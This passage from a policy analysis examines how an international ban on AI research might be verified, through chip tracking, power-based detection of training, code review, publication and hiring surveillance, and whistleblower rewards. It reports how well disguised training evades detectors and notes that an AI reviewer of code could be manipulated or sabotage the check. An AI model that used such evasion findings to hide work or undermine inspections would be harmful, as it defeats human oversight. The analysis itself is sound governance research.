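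Trade statistics have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of $3.2 billion stands out, but one server with eight H100s, which cost around $250,000 in 2025, would account for less than a ten-thousandth of it.

A registry with location checks would be more precise. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, by inspection, company attestation or a signal from the chip itself. The semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but a congressman said Nvidia representatives told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,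 2026). The bill was still pending in mid-November 2026. Its text covers only chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, so a registry with the same limit would miss most of what was sold. A registry that covered every chip would show inspectors which buildings to visit, but they would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

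Renting chips is easier to trace than buying them, because a cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. Governments have begun to use this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The US export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued the rule to stop firms from renting abroad the chips they may not import. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it would not apply to three Americans renting a server in Ohio. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would go further by requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities. A provider would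 then know who had rented eight chips, but probably not what they were used for.

Nearly all of these measures leave out consumer graphics cards, the chips in gaming computers, which anyone can buy in a shop. Chip registries and ownership databases cover specialised AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards to later research. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. The Transformer paper's experiments would take one H100 about 28 hours, so they would take a single consumer card roughly three and a half to 12 days, if the models fit in its memory. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP would take the same card roughly three to ten months, so a team would want several. Few governments would register every gaming computer to prevent such experiments.

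### Can inspectors recognise an experiment on a chip they monitor?

Inspectors with access to a chip can learn a lot about what it is doing without reading any code. Training a model puts a different load on a chip than inference, which is running a finished model. In both cases, the chip passes data forward through the model to get an output. In training, it then works backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Finally, it adjusts the parameters.

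Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, ranging from laptop to data-centre models, and taught a program to classify them. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then disguised the training in 20 different ways and tested the program on each disguise without having shown it any examples of that disguise. It caught at least 90% of the training under 15 of the disguises, but only 43% under the hardest one.

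A chip's owner controls the software that reports those readings and could falsify them, so the method needs tamper-proof hardware. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of recording. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the model's parameters. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. Their program detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth in only 48% to 88% of recordings at first, but in at least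 98% after they added a rule that looked for the dip.

These methods rely on examples of training, including disguised training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that inspectors could instead record a chip's power draw while it did approved work, then flag any work that looked different. They also warned that many ways of classifying a chip's work seemed easy to fool. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the recording method on one H200. His monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work.

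That is better than Scher and Thiergart's warning would suggest, but a few failures could undermine it. If the original recording of approved work is wrong, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can guard against some of these faults by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. False alarms are also a practical worry. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip facility produced them that often, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour.

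A single meter on a building's power supply would be cheaper to install. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data and found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise tested escaped a full day of monitoring in 13% of cases, and in small tests it required two to four times the normal compute. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

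Their method was designed for large runs, however. In the simulation, one job takes 90% of the computing power, while several small training jobs run in the background whether or not the large job is forbidden. A small experiment on a big cluster would therefore be part of the background noise. Measuring total electricity use wouldn't reliably expose it either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on hidden computation.

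Recognising training doesn't help much below the draft treaty's reporting threshold, where training is legal. Gargiulo and Kulp, like the others, compared training with other work but didn't compare permitted training with forbidden training. The two can be hard to distinguish. A researcher who moves the normalisation layers in a Transformer, whose placement is disputed, has the chip do much the same operations in a different order, so its power draw would probably look very like that of a hospital's chips training a model to read scans. Some inventions would change the chip's activity noticeably, as FlashAttention does by reducing memory traffic. But an ordinary software update can do the same, and an inspector would have to read the code to tell which was responsible. Scher concedes that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips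 do.

Governments could make violations easier to detect by allowing some clusters only to run finished models. Any training on those clusters would then be a violation, and a monitor like Kimpson's could catch it within seconds. People with legitimate models to train would have to use other facilities, where inspectors would face the original problem. The rule also wouldn't affect chips that inspectors don't know about.

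### Following one method to a larger cluster

Suppose again that three researchers with eight H100s have an idea for halving the compute a model needs. They begin with experiments the size of those in the Transformer paper, which take an afternoon. If they own the server, neither satellite images nor electricity use would reveal the work. If they rent it, the provider has their names and might be able to tell that they are training something. Next they spend 11 days testing the method at a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3. That run is still below the reporting threshold, so only its purpose makes it illegal.

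For a test at a hundredth of that size, the researchers have to report the run in advance. They could illegally skip the report and run the test on their own server for months, and the server would look the same from outside as it did before. If they use a monitored cluster to get a result sooner, they have to submit their code, which lets an inspector examine the method itself for the first time.

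Scher considers this review one of the most valuable checks available, because people doing secret research on small clusters have a strong reason to want time on large ones. Inspectors would collect all the code for a training run and check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to advanced AI. An AI system could read the code and report only possible violations, which would protect the owner's commercial secrets. With the draft treaty's list of approved techniques, the reviewer would not have to judge whether an unfamiliar method matters, but harmless new methods would also have to wait for approval.

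A clean review shows only that the reviewer recognised no new method in the submitted code. Inspectors need a further check, such as rerunning the declared job, to confirm that the owner ran that code. The reviewer may also make mistakes. Scher notes that an AI reviewer must be good at the work, resistant to manipulation and not trying to sabotage the check, and that outside inspectors would have to confirm that the review took place every time.

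Some discoveries could be hidden even from an inspector who understood code perfectly, because they hardly appear in the code. A developer who had secretly rediscovered the Chinchilla scaling laws could submit a program that used only approved techniques and differed only in the model's size and the amount of training data. Better training data would be similarly hard to spot. Scher proposes that inspectors also review the data, but says that the tools for verifying which data went into a model need more research, and that it may be hard to define in the agreement what counts as an improvement.

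Inspectors can also test finished models. If a treaty has frozen both compute and research, models should stop improving, so an outside evaluator who finds an unexpectedly good one has reason to investigate. This could catch a discovery that the code reviewer missed, including one hidden in the data. Scher recommends these tests especially where governments won't let inspectors watch development closely.

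The three researchers' method might still go undetected. It halves the compute needed, so a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP can match one of 10^24, a gain equal to about eight months of progress at the old pace of threefold a year. Scher points out that researchers can't yet reliably predict how good a model will be from its compute, data and methods, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators would therefore have trouble showing that a model was eight months ahead of what its compute should allow. Better prompting, which the treaty allows, could also explain the gain. A fiftyfold gain would be much harder to explain away. In either case, an evaluation can justify an investigation but can't identify the method or who invented it, and a developer can avoid evaluation by never showing anyone the model.

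A secret cluster would also avoid the code review. Even with their new method, the three researchers would need about five years to complete 5 × 10^23 FLOP on eight H100s, about five months on 100, and about two weeks on 1,000. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost roughly $30 million, which most rogue academics couldn't afford but a state easily could. A site that size draws about 1 MW, well below the level at which Clymer's program found anything. The checks on scale-up are therefore much stronger against people who have to borrow a large cluster than against a government that can hide a medium-sized one. Tracking new chips would make such a cluster harder to assemble after the treaty began, but wouldn't remove one that already existed.

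Post-training offers fewer chances to catch anyone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty has a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about a year. Researchers improving an open-weight model could stay far below that limit on their own server. They would have no reason to submit code to anyone, and an evaluator could notice the improved model only if they released it or sold access to it.

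## What would papers, code and hiring records reveal?

A team too small to show up in satellite images may still leave written records. Researchers publish papers, share code, upload models, ask questions on forums and change jobs, and most of the records this creates are public or already in some government's files. An agency could search them for forbidden research without knowing where any chips are.

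Publication monitoring would begin with software that collects new papers, code repositories, model uploads and forum posts, because useful methods often appear outside journals first. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in late 2024 as code and a blog post, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train its Kimi K2 model. A classifier, probably a language model, would compare each item with the treaty's definition of restricted research and discard most items. Specialists would read the rest, decide which broke the rules, and pass the authors' names to the national agency.

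The volume of formal papers is manageable. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. The researchers used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers, after checking the method against papers labelled by hand. If a classifier used to enforce the treaty wrongly flagged 1% of the 2024 papers, specialists would have about 120 false positives to read.

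Checking code and models is a bigger job than checking papers. Scher and colleagues cite about 100 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2023, and 8 million users on Hugging Face, where people share AI models, in April 2025. AI may also be increasing the number of papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a finding that authors who use language models post 36% more papers a month on the preprint server arXiv, though prolific authors may have been quicker to adopt the tools.

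These records are harder to classify than to collect. The conference study looked at how researchers documented their work, which a reader can check in the text. A treaty classifier would have to judge whether a method makes AI more capable in general, and the paper may not make that clear. The 2017 Transformer paper presented its design mainly as a better way to translate languages, and byte-pair encoding also came from translation research. Since the draft treaty permits work on particular applications, a conscientious reviewer could have approved both.

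Inspectors would also have a lot of applied research to check. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) traced 72,560 AI-related papers to medical device companies alone. Nearly all of these papers would presumably be legal, but a few might contain a training method that works just as well on a language model.

### What nuclear inspectors have found in the literature

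The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, already monitors scientific literature, and Scher thinks its practice would carry over to public AI research with little change. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) describes how the agency's staff were developing the method. The staff took records of papers from the IAEA's database and two commercial ones, and patents from the European Patent Office. They then used Palantir software to help find links in the data, such as who was collaborating with whom, within a country and across borders.

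The analysts compare the results with what each state has declared. If scientists publish work on a process that their government never declared, the agency has a reason to ask about it. Patent applications can give an earlier warning, because inventors often file them before publishing.

Egypt is the clearest success. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's investigation began with documents that current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had published openly. The agency raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004 and then inspected several times. Goldschmidt (2009) lists what Egypt had failed to declare, including 67 kg of an imported uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal and a series of experiments. Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations.

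The Egyptian scientists had openly put their names to the work. More secretive programmes became known in other ways. South Korea admitted its undeclared experiments in 2004 while preparing to accept stricter inspections. An Iranian exile group publicly named two of Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors uncovered much of the rest the following year.

Egypt's papers also led inspectors to material they could weigh. In AI, a follow-up visit might find only eight chips that the owner may legally keep, because the owner would have had time to delete the code. But inspectors would depend less on the visit, because the draft treaty bans publishing restricted research as well as doing it. A paper that describes a forbidden method and names its inventors is already good evidence of a violation.

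Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, have tried to automate more of this work with two methods that only cover researchers who publish. Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024), in *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, look for early signs of proliferation in research articles. Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues study how influence spreads through networks of co-authors.

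False papers are a further risk. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that deliberate falsehoods, including in the scientific literature, could compromise this kind of analysis. Language models have made false papers easy to produce, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions cases of people publishing AI-generated papers under a real researcher's name without consent. Under a research ban, such a forgery could put an innocent person under criminal investigation.

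### Who would still publish?

People who still publish once it is a crime are an unusual group. Some think the ban is wrong and break it openly, and Scher expects such people might also organise events. Others are careless, and leave a repository public or describe too much of their work in a forum question. The largest group would probably be people who don't realise their work is restricted, and an official letter would stop most of them.

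A secret state project would publish nothing. An established company might publish some permitted work and keep the rest as a trade secret. Rogue academics are the most likely of Scher's three kinds of violator to be caught through their papers, because academics usually want credit for their discoveries. But those who care more about the result than the credit can keep quiet too. Publication monitoring therefore can't show that a country is complying, because even if forbidden papers stopped appearing, the research could still be going on unpublished.

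Monitoring would still make secret work harder. A team that can't publish gets no corrections from outsiders, and small experiments are easy to misread. The dispute over normalisation layers lasted for years even with open publication.

### Can silence be a clue?

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through foreign journals for new work on fission. He had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. He found that nobody in the United States, Britain or Germany had published on fission for two years, the Linda Hall Library recounts. Flerov rightly took the missing papers as a sign of secret work, and he wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme. The army released him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence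 had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

The silence in American journals was deliberate. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried in spring 1939 to restrict what their colleagues published about chain reactions. During the war, the editors of *Physical Review* held back papers relevant to the bomb until 1946 because they feared German scientists would use them (APS News, 2024, recounts the editors' letters). The secrecy kept the details from Flerov, but he inferred from it that there was something to hide.

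He could draw a conclusion from the lack of papers because physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission until just before. The topic was narrow, he knew it well, and physicists in several countries stopped publishing on it at about the same time. Even so, he learned only that the programmes probably existed. He couldn't tell where they were or how far they had got, and Germany's never came close to a bomb.

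A ban on AI research would remove the contrast that Flerov relied on, because everyone who obeyed it would stop publishing on the forbidden topics at the same time. AI companies have also been sharing less of their research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers (recalled in Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper's report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Later in 2025 Meta told its research laboratory FAIR to put papers through additional review. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, by Huang and Weinberg, reports that some FAIR members disliked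 the change.

Companies also disclose less about their finished models. Stanford University (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 for transparency, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The criteria changed between the two years, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but Meta's drop from 60 to 31 reflects real changes in what it publishes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of their largest systems. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets (summarised in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

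A company that publishes nothing about its training methods in 2026 is behaving normally. A researcher who used to publish steadily and stops altogether, instead of moving to a permitted topic, might be doing banned work in secret. But such a researcher has usually taken a job at a company that restricts publishing, and this is most common among the talented young academics most worth watching. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Schneier cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

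It is more suspicious when a group of researchers stops publishing at the same time. Three people wouldn't stand out, but if 30 specialists in training methods at one country's universities all stopped within a year, a rival's analysts would probably notice, provided they had recorded who was publishing what before the ban.

### Checks inside registered organisations

Scher proposes that organisations and individuals likely to do restricted research declare themselves and accept checks at several stages of their work, so governments would not have to wait for them to publish.

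Researchers would register a plan before starting a project, and the authorities would screen it for forbidden research. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidents, but it also makes excuses harder. If forbidden research turns up later, either the authorities misjudged the plan or the researchers evaded the process, which is a serious offence in itself. American universities already review experiments on human subjects in advance. Those reviews are slow, and AI researchers try many ideas and drop most of them, so the authorities would have to automate much of the screening.

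Nobody can reliably predict what a line of research will lead to. Multi-query attention looked unimportant even to readers of the finished paper, and a reviewer who had seen only the research plan would have known less.

While the work is under way, an AI system would screen the organisation's code. Unlike the code review for monitored clusters, this screening would cover all research and production code, and possibly experiment logs and documents. It could therefore catch a forbidden method while it was still a small experiment. Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them for this purpose.

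Screening works only on code that inspectors get to see. An engineer at a registered company could test an idea at home, and a dishonest company could keep a second set of files. Scher suggests several ways to narrow the gap:

- software on work devices that records what employees do, with inspectors overseeing it
- secured offices where staff may not bring personal devices
- a cryptographically signed record of all code, which would make later changes visible
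- regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is going on

The statements would be cheap, but Scher concedes that they would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

Finally, researchers would submit their results for review before publication. The United States already restricts some patents and some information on nuclear weapons in this way, and Google DeepMind and Meta now review their own papers for commercial reasons. A government could add its own check to these companies' reviews instead of building a new system. Researchers would also have to stop developing code in public repositories, at least in high-risk fields, because review can't keep a method secret if it is already online.

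These checks might drive away the people they are meant to cover. Some FAIR employees said that Meta's stricter review limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In mid-2023, 12 researchers and engineers joined Google DeepMind for every one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 only about two did. Nolan's sources mainly blame rival pay offers and poor morale, though analysts at Zeki Data, which compiled the figures, think the publication rules may have contributed. After a ban, some of those who left a heavily monitored company might end up somewhere with no monitoring.

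These checks would probably help an honest company find most of its own accidental violations, and a dishonest company would have to let more of its staff know about the deception. But the checks cover only registered organisations, so they would miss three people with a server in a spare room unless governments registered individuals too.

### How many people would governments have to follow?

Governments need to know who people are to register them or keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of people critical to frontier AI is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model.

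The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Scher and colleagues reached this estimate by counting the 2,708 contributors named in announcements and reports on six models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3, and then allowing for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish such lists. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI; 4.8 million have taken a single popular online course in machine learning.

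The figure of 5,000 now looks too low. Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026, though it may define those roles more broadly than Scher and colleagues do. Nolan notes that the count may be too low because it relies on public information. The industry is also growing quickly. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, so any list of names would soon be out of date.

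Suppose one official can track 50 people, checking each one's job, travel and publications. This ratio is invented to give a sense of scale. Tracking 5,000 people would take 100 officials and tracking 70,000 would take 1,400, which a coalition led by the United States and China could easily afford. Tracking 20 million would take 400,000 officials, compared with the IAEA's staff of about 2,500. Close tracking of individuals therefore stops being practical somewhere above the number of conference-goers, and governments could only run automated searches on larger groups.

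The shorter lists leave out many of the people who matter for small-compute research. Luan was counting people he would trust with an enormous budget, but a team with eight chips doesn't need anyone who can manage one. A staff list from the top companies would also miss most academics and the hobbyists who compete in the NanoGPT speedrun. Conference attendance is a better guide to who could find a new method, though many attendees never will.

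### What employment records can show

The employment tracking in Article IX would cover people who have worked on restricted topics or in neighbouring fields. Its drafters cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. An organisation that pays a scientist's salary knows where that person works and gives them less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. A research ban would put many AI researchers out of work, so a similar scheme might be useful for both reasons.

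For everyone else, governments would have to combine several kinds of record. Professional profiles show job changes, but people write their own and can leave things out. Co-authorship shows who has worked together, and analysts can follow a whole team from one paper. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 researchers named on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper had since left the company. Job advertisements show what skills an organisation is looking for, but three friends can work together without advertising. Visa applications usually name an employer and a job, but they cover only people who cross a border. Payroll and tax records cover almost everyone in legal work, but they show who pays people, not what work they do.

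Famous researchers are easy to track without a special system. Transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI in June 2026 made the news. Less prominent people are harder to track. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Some of the other 40% founded companies that had yet to show what they were working on. A recruit to a secret project could easily pass for one of them.

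No published study seems to have used hiring data to find an undisclosed AI project. Zeki began with ten known companies. The medical device study began with a list of 5,652 companies and searched for papers by people affiliated with them. Both show that analysts can learn a lot about an organisation once they know it exists. For a fairer test, researchers could take a project that was once secret and is now public, and check whether the records available while it was secret would have revealed it.

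Employment records are most useful to a government policing its own citizens. The state controls the best of them, payroll and tax files, so it can hide a secret project by listing the researchers as employees of a weather bureau. A rival government would see only public profiles and its own visa files, and would have to trust the other records or steal them. Someone who does forbidden research in the evenings wouldn't show up in any of these records.

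### How many of the alarms would be false?

A government could combine all this data in an automated screen that flags suspicious people. Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when violators are rare. If 50 of 50,000 researchers were breaking the ban, a screen that flagged 90% of violators and 1% of everyone else would flag 45 violators and about 500 innocent people. The researcher counts and flag rates are invented for illustration.

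The screen flags 45 of the 50 violators. It also flags 1% of the 49,950 innocent people, or about 500. About one in twelve of the roughly 545 people flagged is therefore a violator. The table gives the results for groups of other sizes, assuming that each contains the same 50 violators.

| Group screened | People | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
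| Staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 45 | 50 | about 1 in 2 |
| The illustration above | 50,000 | 45 | 500 | 1 in 12 |
| Conference attendees | 70,000 | 45 | 700 | 1 in 17 |
| People with basic AI skills | 20 million | 45 | 200,000 | 1 in 4,400 |

A hit rate of one in twelve is good enough to be useful. National police forces could look into 545 people, though not 200,000, as long as a flag led to a discreet check and not an arrest. Repeating the screen adds to the harm. If it ran every month and its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would flag about 11% of innocent researchers within a year.

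A second screen using different data would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Counting only people flagged by both screens would leave about 40 violators and only five innocent people, though it would miss ten violators instead of five. In practice the errors would overlap. A researcher who lost a job because of the ban would drop out of the payroll records, stop publishing and perhaps delete a professional profile, and would therefore look suspicious on every measure. The IAEA also combines sources, and Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) describe its efforts to do so more systematically. But its inspectors can also measure nuclear material, and no equivalent measurement exists for a small AI team.

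The 90% detection rate is the least certain number. Rahman and Tajdari could test their training detector because they knew which of their recorded runs were training. Nobody has a list of known secret AI researchers to test a screen on, so a government couldn't tell whether its screen was catching 90% of them or 10%.

Small teams are vulnerable because finding one member may expose the others. If the screen had an independent 10% chance of missing each violator, it would miss all three members of a team only once in a thousand times. But three people who keep their ordinary jobs and publish nothing would be hidden for the same reason, so a screen that missed one would probably miss them all.

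## Would insiders or inspectors expose a small secret team?

Even if a team leaves no useful records, its members know what the others are doing. Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, eight of which are for finding covert projects. He ranks whistleblowers first among those eight, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants.

Scher's ranking is an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks. An insider can explain what the work is for, which inspectors can't learn from a power meter or a satellite image. A reporting line also needs no new technology, and Scher considers it among the least intrusive measures and the hardest to use for repression. He may be too optimistic about repression, because people can use a reporting line to denounce a rival, especially if the line pays for tips.

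### What would make someone report?

An insider first needs a safe way to reach the authorities. Scher proposes secure channels, including anonymous ones. These may not be enough in a secret state project, where the employer can control employees' phones and movements. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that inspectors also meet employees regularly in person. If inspectors talk to everyone, the person who reports something doesn't stand out.

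Immunity from prosecution is probably more important for a small team than a large one. An accountant at a company of 200 might notice something wrong without having done any forbidden research, but in a team of five, everyone who knows enough to report the crime has probably committed it. The US Justice Department has the same problem with companies that secretly fix prices, and it offers immunity to the first one that confesses. Each conspirator then has to worry that another will confess first. The same offer could worry members of a research team, though less so if they are close friends.

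Insiders in a state project may be more afraid for their families than for themselves, so Scher suggests offering asylum to relatives too. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which gives some precedent for expecting results. Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that forbidden research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and the replies filled nearly 700 pages. But Schlesinger wanted the information, whereas a leader who had approved a secret AI project could make the declaration without meaning it.

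Scher models rewards for informants on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants who volunteer original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants shared $83 million.

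Most years have no case that large. The SEC paid just over $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It had paid more than $255 million the year before, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. The agency received about 27,000 tips in 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people, and refused awards to 275 claimants. A hotline for secret AI research would need staff to sort through a similar volume of useless reports, some of which would accuse innocent people.

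The payment rules would not work for small-compute research, because all the SEC's award money comes from penalties that violators have paid. One informant in 2025 earned an award but received nothing, because the agency had not collected any money in the case. Three researchers with eight H100s would be unlikely to have $1 million to pay. Even if a court confiscated their $250,000 server and gave the informant 30% of its value, the reward would be $75,000. That is less than two months' pay for a senior engineer at a leading AI company, going by the salaries of $500,000 to $3 million in Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

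Governments would therefore have to pay fixed rewards out of taxes, and they could afford large ones. At a hypothetical $10 million for each confirmed team, exposing 100 teams would cost $1 billion, less than half of what the SEC has paid whistleblowers since 2010. But a reward that large could tempt someone to recruit friends into a forbidden project and then report them.

The SEC guards against this partly by reducing awards for informants who took part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. In 2025 it reduced four awards on those grounds and eight others because the informant had waited too long to report. In a small research team, those rules would penalise almost everyone able to report. A better rule would pay recruits in full and deny the reward to whoever started the project. The SEC's results also don't show how well rewards work, because nobody knows how much fraud goes unreported.

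### What protection do insiders have now?

Employees of AI companies can risk a lot of money by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter in which they complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

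The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it covers only government employees. Private employees rely on separate laws that mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend that standard to AI workers. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and added contractors. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section against retaliation. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

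They consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals but see gaps in it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect people who go public after official channels have failed, and to let courts stop retaliation before a case is over.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is in force and protects certain employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues describe this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Eight H100s would need about a thousand years to do that much computation. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all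 three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. It covers contractors, volunteers and shareholders as well as employees, but offers no rewards. Organisations with fewer than 50 workers are generally exempt from having to set up an internal reporting channel, though their staff can still report directly to the authorities. The AI Act doesn't forbid research into better algorithms, so the EU would have to extend the protection to cover a new ban.

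A ban would solve one of these problems by itself, because an employee who reported the research would then be reporting a crime, and many existing statutes protect people who do that. But these statutes mainly protect people's jobs. They would help an engineer at Google who discovered a hidden project there, but do little for one of five friends working in a spare room, who has no employer to sue and may be facing prison.

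### How much does the size of the team matter?

Suppose each member of a secret team has the same probability p of exposing it in any one year. If the team has n members and works for T years, the probability that somebody exposes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

A team of n people working for T years has nT person-years in which somebody could talk. Five people working for three years have 15. If the chance of a leak in each person-year, p, is 1%, the chance of no leak in 15 person-years is 0.99^15, or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of exposure. For 200 people over three years, the chance of exposure is 99.8%. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for secret AI research.

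A leak also has to come early enough to prevent the discovery. At this rate, authorities would wait an average of 20 years for someone in a team of five to talk, compared with six months for a team of 200. If five people needed six months to finish the project, including time spent on failed ideas, the chance that one of them would talk before they finished would be about 2.5%.

Rewards and immunity would have to raise p to about 4.5% to give an even chance of exposing a five-person team within three years. That doesn't seem impossible, but it means that each year four or five of every 100 people who had chosen to join a criminal project would report it.

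An insider is more likely to expose at least one team if many are breaking the ban. With 20 separate teams of five, the chance of this happening within three years is 95%, and publicity about that case might frighten the others. On average, though, about 17 of the 20 would remain secret, which would still be a problem if AI progress depends on rare discoveries that any one team could make.

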